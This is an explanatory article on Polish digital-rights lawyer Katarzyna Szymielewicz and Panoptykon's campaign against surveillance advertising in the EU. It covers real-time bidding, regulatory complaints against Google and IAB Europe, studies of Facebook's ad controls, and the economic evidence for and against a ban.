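# Katarzyna Szymielewicz's case against surveillance advertising and the campaign to ban it in the EU

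## What is surveillance advertising, and who is Katarzyna Szymielewicz?

Surveillance advertising, also called behavioural or tracking-based advertising, is advertising that companies choose for a person using records of that person's behaviour and guesses based on those records. It helps pay for much of what people read and watch online for free, and it depends on companies recognising the same person repeatedly. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, a Polish lawyer who leads the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group in Warsaw, thinks it does people too much harm, and she and her organisation joined a European campaign to ban it. Instead of a ban, the European Union adopted two laws in 2022 that restrict some uses of personal data in advertising but leave the business lawful.

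### Szymielewicz and Panoptykon

Szymielewicz has degrees in law from the University of Warsaw and in development studies from London's School of Oriental and African Studies. From 2005 to 2009 she was an associate at the international law firm Clifford Chance. Her speaker profile for Privacy Conference 2018, *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, lists data protection among her fields there. In 2009 she co-founded Panoptykon, and she is still its president.

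The Panoptykon Foundation's *What is Panoptykon* describes the founders as a group of young people who doubted that new technology was a cure for everything. Their first intervention concerned the data that Warsaw's public transport system collected from passengers, and the group has worked on surveillance by both the state and companies ever since. The name comes from the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a guard tower, so prisoners never know when the guard is looking and have to behave as if he always were.

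From 2012 to 2020 Szymielewicz was also vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of privacy and civil-rights organisations with 33 members in 2018. Panoptykon is small. In 2024 she told Maximilian Henning, in *No change has happened, absolutely none*, that two of its lawyers, including herself, worked on EU matters and two on Polish ones. She said she sometimes came close to regretting the effort spent on Europe, but that problems in Poland stemmed from the practices of global companies and mistakes in EU regulation. She has also been a senior adviser to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, where her subjects include the use of inferred data in advertising. Inferred data consists of traits that a person never disclosed but that a company deduces by statistical comparison.

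Advertising remains central to her criticism of the large platforms. Polskie Radio, in *Polish digital rights group warns EU may be running out of time* (2026), reported her account of how a platform declines. The company attracts users with a free or very cheap service, brings in advertisers, and lets quality fall once both groups depend on it. Users end up paying money, giving up still more data or spending more time watching ads.

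### Matching an ad to a page or to a person

In January 2019, Szymielewicz and Karolina Iwańska, then her colleague at Panoptykon, described how this business works in a Polish-language report, *Śledzenie i profilowanie w sieci* ("Tracking and Profiling on the Web"). The report draws on published research, reports from campaigners and the industry, and long conversations with people who worked in advertising companies. Szymielewicz and Iwańska did not measure the traffic themselves, and they warned that they could show only a small part of the system, because even technical experts struggle to reconstruct what happens to the data. The report is therefore most reliable on the format of the auctions, for which the industry publishes its standards, and less certain on what companies do with the data afterwards.

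The dispute rests on the difference between contextual and surveillance advertising. Contextual advertising matches ads to the page, so an article about cars carries car ads whoever reads it. Surveillance advertising matches ads to the reader, so two people who open the same article may see different ads, such as one for a pushchair and one for a bank loan.

According to Szymielewicz and Iwańska, publishers moved towards the second kind because advertisers changed what they paid for. Advertisers used to pay for the number of people who saw an ad, but more and more contracts tied the publisher's income to the number who left their contact details or bought the product. A publisher who has to deliver buyers wants to know a great deal about its visitors, including their age, income, past purchases and even personality. Szymielewicz and Iwańska put European spending on online advertising at €48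 billion in 2017, double the figure of five years earlier. That total covers every format, including contextual ads and ads in search results, so it doesn't measure surveillance advertising alone.

### One auction, step by step

Publishers keep their best ad space for large clients and sell much of the rest through real-time bidding, an automated auction held while a page loads. Advertisers bid for an "impression", a single showing of one ad to a particular visitor.

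Targeting starts before anyone opens a page. Advertisers know from loyalty schemes and online shops who has bought their product. The media agencies that plan their campaigns work out what those buyers have in common, then look for similar people who have not bought yet. The industry calls this target a "look-alike". Building it is a form of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Szymielewicz and Iwańska then describe a standard transaction, which runs roughly as follows.

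1. Someone opens a page, and the browser connects to the website.
2. The site checks whether it already has an identifier for this visitor and assigns one if it does not. It then alerts its ad server, the software that fills the advertising space.
3. The ad server passes details of the space and of the visitor to a supply platform, which sells on the publisher's behalf.
4. The supply platform puts the impression up for sale on an ad exchange, and usually on several at once.
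5. The exchange sends a message, the bid request, to the demand platforms that buy for advertisers.
6. Each demand platform looks for the identifier in its own database and pulls in whatever else it can find, such as past purchases or pages that the visitor has just left. It compares the result with the look-alike and decides whether to bid, and how much.
7. The highest bidder wins the right to show its ad and to store the visitor's identifying data.

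The sixth step works only if the buyer can recognise the seller's visitor as someone it has encountered before. On phones this was easy in 2019, because each device had one fixed advertising number that all the intermediaries used to identify its user. On computers each company assigns its own number and typically keeps it in a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser. Companies therefore swap their numbers through cookie syncing, so that one firm learns that its visitor 123 is another firm's visitor 987. Data brokers, companies that gather personal data from shops, banks and other websites and sell it on, can add more information about the visitor. One of the largest, the American firm Acxiom, had information on 700 million consumers by 2019, with an average of 3,000 items on each.

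The bid request matters most to the privacy argument, because it goes to every potential buyer and not only to the winner. Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade association, wrote the two dominant standards for it. A standard request, as Szymielewicz and Iwańska list its contents, contains the identifier that the supply platform has given the visitor. It also contains a link, which can reveal the page that the visitor is about to see, the page they came from or the words they typed into a search engine, together with a category for the page. Their example of a category is help for victims of violence. If the supply platform has them, the request adds:

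- year of birth
- sex
- location
- IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection)
- interests
- any other data that the company holds on the visitor

The list doesn't include a name or street address. Advertisers have little use for either because they want to know how likely the person is to buy. Leaving them out protects the visitor less than it seems to, because the identifier stays the same from one auction to the next and each auction can add to the profile linked to it.

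In 2019 the transaction took about 200 milliseconds, and an impression cost $0.0005 on average. The price depended on how much the profile contained, how well it matched what an advertiser was looking for, and the user's location and the time of day. The Polish privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik, whose findings the two authors cite, found that profiles of American users cost twice as much as those of French users. He also found that prices rose between midnight and eight in the morning, when advertisers were competing for fewer people online.

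A visitor's data could reach hundreds of companies in that fifth of a second. The rules of the largest exchanges, including Google's, allowed only the winner of an auction to keep the data and add it to a profile. Szymielewicz and Iwańska considered this weak protection, because a company had to win only one auction to keep a visitor's data under those rules. Losing bidders were required by contract to delete the data, but there was no public evidence of whether or how anyone enforced this. In the same month, Panoptykon took its objections to the authorities by joining the complaints against Google and other advertising firms described in Fortune (2019).

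### The pharmacy and the recipes

The 2019 report illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A visitor to an online pharmacy agrees to tracking by its "trusted partners", the term websites use for outside companies they allow to track visitors. Some Polish portals had as many as 700 of them. The visitor later browses low-fat recipes on a cooking site, where the pharmacy, still tracking them, buys space for an ad for slimming supplements. Because the visitor consented to tracking only at the pharmacy, they may well think the ad is a coincidence.

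Szymielewicz and Iwańska do not describe the auction behind this ad, but it would follow the steps above. The cooking site's supply platform offers the chance to show the visitor an ad, and the bid request carries an identifier and the address of the recipe page. A demand platform that buys for the pharmacy matches the identifier to the number the visitor received on the pharmacy's site. It can now tell that a pharmacy customer is reading about low-fat food, so it has reason to bid more than a rival that knows only that someone is reading a recipe.

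A contextual advertiser could have placed the same ad on the same page because the recipes were low in fat, and the reader would have noticed no difference. But here a record remains, which lets the pharmacy connect a visit to its shop with an apparent wish to lose weight that the visitor never mentioned to anyone. Such a record comes close to sensitive data, the special categories in EU law that include health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. It may also be wrong, since people read low-fat recipes because they are cooking for a parent with heart trouble, or because they like the food. In Szymielewicz and Iwańska's three-layer account of the digital profile, such guesses make up the layer over which people have the least control, and advertisers may value it more than any other.

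### Facebook and Google

The largest platforms have less need to share profiles. Facebook users log in to an account, so the company can link years of behaviour to one identity without matching cookies with other companies. An advertiser describes the audience it wants, and Facebook shows the ad to users who fit the description. Facebook also auctions its ad space, but inside its own systems. It sells access to the audience without giving the advertiser each viewer's profile.

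The descriptions can be very detailed. According to Szymielewicz and Iwańska, Facebook could generate thousands of categories for its clients in 2019, including childless couples in big cities and people who planned to buy a BMW within two months, with the sum they were ready to spend. Google sells ads on its own services using its own data, and it also runs an exchange on which other companies trade. Szymielewicz and Iwańska concluded that Google controlled every key role in the market, since it bought and sold ad space and supplied data and analysis to both buyers and sellers.

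This difference affects what a law would have to do. In the open auction, a great many companies each receive some of a person's data, and nobody can get it back, while on a platform one company accumulates nearly all of it. A rule that only removed personal data from bid requests would change the exchanges considerably but leave Facebook's main business as it was, perhaps with fewer competitors.

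### Tracking technology and EU law by 2026

Third-party cookies, which outside companies use to follow people across sites, have lasted longer than the industry expected. Safari and Firefox block them, but Chrome still accepts them. In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) found ordinary third-party cookies on 75% of the popular websites they examined, after Google had given up most of its own project to replace them. Since February 2025, Google's advertising products have also allowed fingerprinting, which recognises a device by features such as its screen resolution and installed fonts and leaves the user no file to delete (Georgetown Law, *Digital Fingerprinting*, 2026). On phones, however, Apple has since 2021 required apps to ask permission before they track anyone, and most users refuse, according to Georgetown Law.

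The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018, less than a year before Szymielewicz and Iwańska published their report. It sets the conditions under which companies may collect and use such data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries, including some limits on how they target ads. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, regulates the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and limits how they may combine personal data from different services.

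## Why does she argue that consent and privacy settings do not protect people?

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data for advertising if the person agrees, and the large platforms offer settings that turn off some kinds of ads. Both protections work only if people know what companies hold about them. Szymielewicz thinks people mostly don't, and she explained why in a 2019 essay for Quartz, *Your digital identity has three layers, and you can only protect one*.

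### Three layers of a profile

Szymielewicz compares a digital profile to an onion. The outer layer is what people share knowingly, such as posts, private messages, likes, search queries and answers to online quizzes. The next layer is what companies observe, including where someone is, when they go online, how long they spend on an article, how fast they type and how they move their fingers on the screen. Location records alone can expose relationships, because two phones that spend every night in the same house probably belong to a family or a couple.

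The innermost layer is inferred data, which covers things people would be unlikely to reveal. Szymielewicz's examples include IQ, addictions, illnesses and whether a couple is about to separate. In a milder example, a parent posts photos of a newborn and the system labels the parent as a buyer of nappies. The parent chose to post the photos but cannot see the rule that turned them into a prediction.

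Szymielewicz argues that people control only what they share. This is a little too strong for data that companies observe, since she recommends blocking tracking scripts and denying apps access to location, and Apple's permission prompt has since given iPhone users more control. Her argument is much harder to rebut for data that companies infer. Someone who posts almost nothing still leaves some traces, which a company can compare with the records of people who post a great deal.

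### The harms she draws from it

Szymielewicz argues that advertisers want these guesses because they help to find a person's weak points and automatic reactions. There is evidence that companies have sought out sick people in this way. The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) reported that the maker of a drug for Wilson's disease, a rare genetic condition, had aimed ads at users interested in "genetic disorder". Ads for a migraine drug went to people interested in the "international classification of headache disorders". The investigation also shows how crude the guesses can be, since the makers of a cancer treatment had targeted people interested in bourbon and Corona beer.

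She also worries about errors. A correlation that holds for most people can be wrong about an unusual person, and a company that profits from being right on average has little reason to correct the exceptions. She imagines a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant lives in the "wrong" district, and an employer who rejects a candidate whose social network looks thin. She adds that political campaigns use the same methods to profile voters and target messages. In their January 2019 report, Szymielewicz and Iwańska also describe companies that calculate what each customer is worth and rank customers by that value. A seller could use such a ranking to charge two people different prices for the same thing.

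The essay illustrates most of these harms with imagined cases, and its main real example is a poor one. Szymielewicz wrote that China ranked every citizen under a "social credit score", but China had no single national score, only blacklists and various local trials. The evidence of discrimination in advertising is stronger. Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025) lists cases of job ads that reached men and women unequally, racial discrimination in ads for housing and education, and gambling sites that preyed on users. A ban on surveillance advertising would not stop unfair loans and visa refusals, because a bank or a border agency can score people without advertising.

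In the essay, Szymielewicz wanted companies to show people their profiles and ask them questions instead of guessing, but she did not ask for a ban. She expected the GDPR to help because it gives people the right to see the data that companies generate about them.

### Consent in practice, and a gap in the GDPR

Consent is also weak because privacy policies take so long to read. Szymielewicz and Iwańska cite research from Carnegie Mellon University in which the average policy ran to 2,518 words and took about ten minutes to read. The average smartphone owner used about 27 apps a month, so reading every policy once would have taken four and a half hours. Companies also design their screens to get users to agree. In 2018, the Norwegian Consumer Council found that Facebook, Google and Windows 10 all steered users into giving up more data than the service needed. Common tricks are intrusive default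 settings, extra steps for anyone who wants privacy, and warnings that users who refuse will lose important features.

A person who reads the policy and dislikes it can only go elsewhere, but there is often no rival service, or only ones with similar terms. So many people accept tracking without liking it. Open Rights Group reports that fewer than a fifth of British internet users are happy for companies to use their data in exchange for a free or personalised service.

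In its September 2020 response to the European Commission's consultation on the future DSA, the Panoptykon Foundation (2020) also argued that even full enforcement of the GDPR would leave part of the platforms' power untouched. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Platforms target people partly through statistical correlations, which, according to Panoptykon, are not personal data.

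Suppose a platform has learned that people who join certain groups and read late at night tend to worry about their health. Because this pattern doesn't describe any particular person, nobody can demand to see or delete it. If a user erases her whole history, the platform still has the pattern and can apply it to her again after a few days of new activity.

EU law gives people some protection from such guesses, which become personal data once a platform attaches them to someone's account. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice also ruled that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation count as sensitive data. But people still have no control over the statistical model that produces the guesses about them.

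### The complaints against Google and IAB Europe

Panoptykon took the argument about consent to the Polish data protection authority on 28 January 2019, when it filed complaints against Google and IAB Europe, the advertising industry's European trade body. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, Michael Veale of University College London and Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave had filed similar complaints in Britain and Ireland in September 2018.

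Szymielewicz gave the reasoning two days later in *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening* (2019). The page categories in a bid request can be very sensitive. The IAB's list included "Incest/Abuse Support", and Google's included eating disorders and left-wing politics. Companies that send such a request cannot control what its many recipients do with it, and the visitor cannot find out who those recipients are. Szymielewicz argued that Google and the IAB should answer for this as "controllers", the GDPR's term for those who decide why and how to use personal data, because they wrote the standards that everyone else follows.

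Panoptykon had already tested whether people could at least see their profiles. Between May and December 2018 it sent access requests to Google, leading data brokers and other advertising companies. Most refused to hand over personal data, saying they had trouble identifying the person asking. Their business depended on recognising the same person from one page to the next, but they did not disclose the identifiers they used to do this. The right of access that Szymielewicz's essay relied on was therefore of little use.

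The industry argued that a technical standard does not process anyone's data. In AdExchanger's *Polish Privacy Group Celebrates Data Protection Day With A Nastygram For RTB*, IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's standards body, compared its auction protocol, OpenRTB, to Wi-Fi, which any company can use lawfully or unlawfully, and said the labels describe web pages, not people. Szymielewicz replied that a library may mark a shelf "substance abuse" but may not put the same mark on everyone who walks up to it. She also pointed out that the IAB's own specification "strongly recommended" that companies include identifiers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *The Parties Are Different but the Song Remains the Same*, objected that the complaint would stretch the definition of a controller much too far.

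In February 2019 the complainants published a paper that IAB Europe had sent to the European Commission in 2017. In it, IAB Europe conceded that nobody could tell a user in advance about every company in an auction, and that this seemed incompatible with consent. EDRi's *Google and IAB knowingly enabling intrusive profiling* called the paper proof that the IAB had known of the conflict with the GDPR all along. The IAB called the campaigners' claims "false and intentionally damaging", as McCarthy (2019) reported in *IAB denies any GDPR wrongdoing as complaints are filed with regulators*. IAB Europe had already launched its answer to the problem, the Transparency and Consent Framework, in April 2018. The framework tells websites how to ask for consent and how to pass the visitor's choices to other companies in a short code called the TC String.

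The case against IAB Europe went to the Belgian data protection authority because the association is based in Brussels, and it came to focus on this framework. In February 2022 the authority decided that the TC String is personal data, that IAB Europe was a joint controller and that the framework broke the GDPR. The pop-ups were too vague for users to understand what they were accepting. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan to fix the problems.

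IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the law. The EU court ruled in March 2024 that a TC String is personal data if a company can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also ruled that IAB Europe could be a joint controller for the recording of people's choices, but that this did not automatically make it responsible for what other companies later did with the data.

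On 14 May 2025 the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal, annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds and then ruled on the substance itself. It confirmed that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the TC String and kept the fine, but rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also a joint controller for processing under OpenRTB.

Panoptykon won on the consent pop-up but lost on IAB Europe's responsibility for the auction, where Lowenstein Sandler's objection proved partly right. The court decided only whether IAB Europe was responsible for the auctions, not whether they were lawful. The result was modest compared with what Szymielewicz had hoped for in 2019, when she told AdExchanger that she wanted "strong decisions and high fines", days after the French regulator had fined Google €50 million for failing to obtain valid consent.

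The complaint against Google has achieved less. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's lead regulator in the EU, opened an inquiry into the company's ad exchange in May 2019. As AdExchanger noted in *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement*, the commission can order Google to stop using personal data in its ad products, and other national authorities would have to follow its decision unless one of them objected. The commission had still not published a decision when the Brussels court ruled six years after the inquiry opened.

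### "Joanna" and the health ads

The platforms' own settings do offer users a choice, which Panoptykon tested in 2021 with the help of Piotr Sapieżyński, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. Szymielewicz's colleagues Anna Obem and Karolina Iwańska published the results in EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021).

Panoptykon followed a Facebook user it called Joanna, a young mother who had lost a parent to cancer and was anxious about health. She had complained that Facebook kept showing her ads about serious illness. Over two months, Panoptykon analysed more than 2,000 ads in her feed and found that about one in five concerned health. Many of these showed terminally ill children or mentioned fertility problems. Facebook had also assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology", "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy", most probably because of her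 activity on Facebook and elsewhere online.

Joanna then switched off the health interests in her settings. The ads that advertisers had aimed at those interests disappeared, but Facebook inferred new interests, including "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". When she asked for fewer ads about parenting, their number fell at first but then rose again. The ads that troubled her most, about the health of babies and pregnant women, did not become less frequent. After two months, she saw almost as many disturbing ads as before.

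Obem and Iwańska explain that switching off an interest limits advertisers' options but not Facebook's profiling and ad delivery, so the delivery system can still predict that a user will respond to ads about illness. Joanna used her GDPR right to ask Facebook which data particular ads and interests were based on, but by October 2021 she had received no meaningful answer.

In June and July 2023, Sapieżyński led a second study, which looked at Facebook's recommended posts instead of its ads. Szymielewicz co-wrote the full report. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) ("Worried about your health?"), the feed of a woman with health anxiety, again called Joanna, contained more than 2,500 "suggested for you" posts in just under two months. She considered 1,416 of them toxic, about 56% of the total and 27 a day. Typical headlines were about the sudden death of a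 young man or a possible dangerous cause of itchy armpits. For a week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. She then stopped and waited, but noticed no improvement.

Sapieżyński said this was because her history still resembled that of people who engage with such posts, and Facebook's algorithm treats engagement as a sign that people want more. Szymielewicz said the law did not require platforms to offer this button, but that if they did, it should work.

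Meta, Facebook's owner, describes its controls more favourably, promising in *User Control* that hiding a post will train its systems to deliver fewer like it. In response to an investigation by The Markup, a spokesperson said that Facebook bases health interests on people's activity on the platform, such as the pages they like, and does not use medical history. This does little to answer Panoptykon's objection that Facebook could infer a fear of cancer without any medical records.

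Two cases can show that the controls failed someone, but not how often they fail. Panoptykon also chose people who were already suffering from the problem. Neither study compared Joanna's feed with that of an otherwise identical user who left the settings alone, so nobody knows whether hers would have become even worse if she hadn't changed them.

### Larger tests of the same controls

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, dealt with both problems. They recruited 201 Facebook users and collected 3,868 ads in three rounds about a week apart. They picked some participants at random to press "See less" for ads on parenting or on body weight. They then scored each ad's relevance to the topic as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores, which gives roughly the share of ads on that topic.

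| Topic | Pressed "See less"? | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Yes | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | No | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight | Yes | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight | No | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Part of the increase arose because the researchers had asked participants who saw no ads on their topic to visit the websites of companies that sell such products. People who pressed the button fared somewhat better than the others, but neither difference was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective. However, with only seven or eight ads per person in each round, they could easily have missed a modest effect, so their result is stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

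They suspect the cause is a change in how Facebook sells ads. Between 2022 and 2024 it removed thousands of targeting categories, and it now encourages advertisers to name no interests and let its AI find the audience. This leaves little for a button that blocks targeting by interest to block. If they are right, the list of interests that Joanna edited in 2021 matters even less today.

TikTok's "Not Interested" button, by contrast, shows that a platform can build a control that works, although TikTok hides it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Sapieżyński, tested the button on recommended videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting, not on ads. The team gave automated accounts identical viewing histories, a comparison that the Joanna studies lacked. In an initial test, cooking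 videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. The share fell to 16% for accounts that skipped the videos and to 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account with no history.

The improvement did not always last. Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again and compared them with matching accounts that kept rejecting it. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs when accounts had only skipped it, and in 5 of 15 when they had used "Not Interested". This may be reasonable for most users, since people's interest in a topic like cooking can change. It works badly for someone with health anxiety, who may be unable to resist opening an article about a symptom even though she has asked not to see it.

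## What did the campaign ask the EU to ban, and would a ban have hurt publishers and small firms?

Szymielewicz at first hoped to persuade companies to ask people questions instead of guessing about them. In her 2019 essay for Quartz, she warned that users and marketers could not have an open conversation while they treated each other as an enemy or a resource. Three years later, Panoptykon was asking the European Parliament to ban such guessing. Only the essay appeared under Szymielewicz's own name. The later appeals came from Panoptykon, Iwańska or coalitions, so they show the policy of the group she led, but not necessarily what she would have written herself.

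### How the demands changed

In its September 2020 submission on the DSA, the Panoptykon Foundation made three groups of demands, none of which would have prohibited surveillance advertising. It wanted platforms to explain how they target and personalise content, with one set of disclosures for researchers and watchdogs and another for individual users. It asked for protective default settings and finer controls over data and algorithms. It also asked for interoperability, which would let outside services connect to a platform so that people could manage their data with tools the platform did not design.

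A month later the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider phasing out tracking ads and eventually banning them. In November 2020 Iwańska published a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, *To Track or Not to Track*, that went further than the foundation's submission. She proposed that the ePrivacy Regulation, a planned EU law on the confidentiality of electronic communications, should prohibit companies from tracking and targeting people across websites. The DSA package would then limit the platforms' power to gather data. Publishers could still use simple observations from their own sites if readers had control over that data. A cooking site could advertise pans to someone who had read its recipes the week before, but an online pharmacy could not track its customers to the cooking site.

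Iwańska thought the market would not make this change by itself. According to EDRi's *A vicious circle* (2020), she argued that weak enforcement of the GDPR kept publishers dependent on advertising intermediaries and discouraged them from trying alternatives. Because few publishers tried them, there was little evidence that the alternatives could make money, which gave other publishers another reason to keep using tracking.

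The broadest demand came in June 2021, when Panoptykon and EDRi signed an open letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2021), urging the EU to consider using the DSA to ban surveillance advertising. The letter accompanied the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Time to Ban Surveillance-Based Advertising* (2021), which compared such a ban to earlier ones on asbestos and CFC gases. Panoptykon's documented contributions to the campaign were its signature and Iwańska's report, which the Council cited on contextual advertising.

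Panoptykon led the next appeal itself, writing in September 2021 to the Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee, which was preparing the DSA. EDRi's *Big Tech platforms are hurting us* (2021) puts the number of organisations behind the letter at 50. The letter, published by the Panoptykon Foundation (2021), has 34 signatories, including the European Partnership for Democracy, which signed for 18 member organisations. They wanted platforms not to use personal data for advertising or recommendations by default. This was weaker than a ban because users could still opt in, but anyone who ignored the settings would not have been profiled.

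On 13 January 2022, a week before the Parliament's vote, 17 civil-society groups and 14 companies, including the search engine DuckDuckGo and the analytics firm Piwik PRO, issued a joint statement. According to the Panoptykon Foundation's announcement (2022), the signatories proposed a ban on surveillance advertising, above all on advertising that uses inferred data. The proposal in the statement itself would have allowed some personal targeting, but only with data that people had given specifically for that purpose. For example, a platform could ask users to pick a few subjects, such as hiking or holidays, and show them matching ads.

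This was very close to Szymielewicz's 2019 proposal, except that the law would now require it. It was also less than the signatories of the June 2021 letter had wanted. Iwańska told TechCrunch, in an article reposted by karnatakatechy as *Give users genuine control over ad targeting, MEPs urged* (2022), that she considered a full ban on the use of personal data "unrealistic at this point". She wanted a compromise between a full ban and a system in which consent permitted everything. The campaigners had drafted an amendment, but no member of the Parliament (MEP) had yet agreed to submit it.

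The companies' support showed that some businesses could operate without tracking, but many of the supporters also stood to gain from a ban. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Mojeek and Startpage compete with Google in search, and a ban would have hurt Google much more than them.

### Coalitions, and the missing demand on the DMA

Panoptykon belonged to EDRi, which campaigned for a full ban in 2021 and 2022, after Szymielewicz's term as EDRi's vice-president had ended. Panoptykon, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the Open Rights Group coordinated Liberties' *#StopStalkerAds*, a letter in which about 30 organisations urged MEPs to defend the ePrivacy Regulation against national governments that wanted to weaken it. Panoptykon also helped Amnesty International and Global Witness write a briefing for MEPs before the January 2022 vote.

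Panoptykon had a looser connection with the Tracking-Free Ads Coalition, a group of MEPs who wanted to ban tracking ads, with outside organisations as supporters. Panoptykon's only documented link to the coalition is its membership of EDRi, which joined as a supporter along with more than 25 others when the coalition had 19 MEPs. By September 2021, when the European consumer organisation BEUC (2021) joined, the coalition had 20 MEPs from four political groups and 44 supporting organisations.

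There is little evidence that Panoptykon made a separate demand on the DMA. Its September 2020 submission covered the Commission's plans as one package because the Commission had not yet divided them into two laws. Panoptykon objected to the largest platforms combining data from different services, a practice the DMA later restricted. After the Commission published both proposals in December 2020, the large joint appeals of June 2021, September 2021 and January 2022 all concentrated on the DSA. A committee of the Parliament backed stricter consent rules for ad targeting, and a ban on behavioural targeting of minors, in the DMA as well.

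### The case against a ban

Senior members of the Commission were openly doubtful about a ban. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, said it could "make life difficult" for small and medium-sized firms. Věra Jourová, another vice-president, worried that it could "destroy the existing online advertising system". Both quotations come from the Panoptykon Foundation, which cited them to argue against them.

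There is a serious argument that a ban would have hurt small firms. A large brand can afford to advertise to millions of people who will never buy its product, but a shop that sells left-handed scissors cannot, and there are few websites specifically for left-handed people where it could advertise instead. Targeting lets the shop pay to reach only people who seem likely to buy. IAB Europe's *The Wider Socio-Economic and Cultural Value of Targeted Advertising in Europe* (2021) warned that a blanket ban would endanger Europe's media as well as its small businesses.

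Industry supporters also estimated the financial effect of a ban. In *The Value of Personalized Advertising in Europe*, Mueller and Castro (2021) estimated that it would threaten about €6 billion of income for European app makers, who depend on the higher revenue from targeted ads to offer their apps for free. They noted that the sector employs 1.5 million people, but that is its whole workforce, not the number of jobs at risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained in *The EU Is on the Cusp of Banning Personalized Ads* (2022) that campaigners dismissed the benefits to small firms without evidence.

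Better evidence for Vestager's worry comes from a study of Meta's advertisers. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when Meta cannot use data about what people do on other companies' sites, such as whether they buy something after seeing an ad. Meta then has to aim ads at people who are likely to click instead of people who are likely to buy. For the typical advertiser, the cost of winning one additional customer would rise by roughly a third, and small advertisers would lose more than large ones. The team included Meta employees and relied on the company's data, but the result is hard to dismiss because it comes from experiments. A full ban would presumably cost these advertisers more, since Meta also couldn't use data about what people do on its own platforms.

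Estimates of the effect on publishers vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *Does It Benefit Small Businesses* (2021) draws on *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (2019), which campaigners often cite. In it, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti examined millions of ad sales at a large American media company and found that publishers earned only about 4% more when the visitor had a cookie. The result depends on how well they adjusted for other differences between visitors with and without cookies.

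Google's attempt to replace third-party cookies allowed a cleaner test, because the company switched them off for a small, randomly chosen share of Chrome browsers. In the field experiment *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, Garrett Johnson of Boston University and colleagues found that publishers earned roughly 30% less from browsers without these cookies, and that Google's replacement recovered very little of the loss.

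Random assignment makes 30% the more credible figure for what a publisher loses when one visitor cannot be tracked and most others can. But it is a poor forecast of a ban's effect, because advertisers in the experiment who wanted tracked visitors could bid on the other browsers. Under a ban, no publisher could offer tracked visitors, so advertisers would have to buy contextual ads or spend the money elsewhere. Publishers would lose well under 30% if most of the money stayed on the web, but they could lose more if it moved to television or to platforms that found a way around the law. No country has banned surveillance advertising outright, so nobody has observed which would happen.

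Google's replacement for cookies has since failed, which Grib and colleagues blame partly on the industry's reluctance to give up technology that works. Opponents of a ban can take this reluctance as a sign that tracking is worth a lot to the companies that use it. It also fits Iwańska's account of a vicious circle, in which no company wants to be the first to stop tracking.

### What the campaign's own figures measure

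Panoptykon and its allies answered that publishers could earn more without tracking. Their evidence came from a handful of publishers.

| Publisher | Reported gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster | 76%, up to 79% or 149% | Ad revenue before and after it dropped tracking |
| A Norwegian news group | 391% | Earnings from contextual ads and from tracking ads |
| TV2, a Norwegian news site | 210% | Average price of the two kinds of ads |

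The three figures for NPO come from the campaigners. EDRi gave 76%, according to NLnet (2021), while the Norwegian Consumer Council gave "up to 79%". The 149% comes from a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, summarised in Digital Content Next's *Surveillance advertising isn't just problematic, it eats publisher profits* (2021). The figures probably differ because they cover different periods, but in each period NPO's revenue might also have grown for other reasons.

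Computer Weekly reported that when Ster, which sells NPO's advertising, introduced clear consent banners in 2018, only 10% of visitors agreed to tracking cookies and revenue fell significantly. If the campaigners measured the later growth from that low point, some of it was a recovery. NPO's case is therefore good evidence that a publisher whose visitors mostly refuse tracking can do well with contextual ads, but much weaker evidence about a publisher whose visitors still accept it.

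The Norwegian figures have a different weakness. They compare two kinds of ads sold in the same period, so if contextual ads got the better positions, they would have earned more even if tracking had some value. Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022), a briefing for MEPs that Panoptykon helped to write, wrongly said that the Norwegian group's revenues had "increased" by 391%. That figure is the difference between the two kinds of ads, not growth in the group's income.

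A fourth example, the *New York Times*, stopped showing surveillance ads to European readers after the GDPR took effect, and its advertising revenue kept growing. But few publishers are so well known that advertisers will pay for space without targeting. The Norwegian Consumer Council admitted that no one knew for certain whether most publishers could repeat these results.

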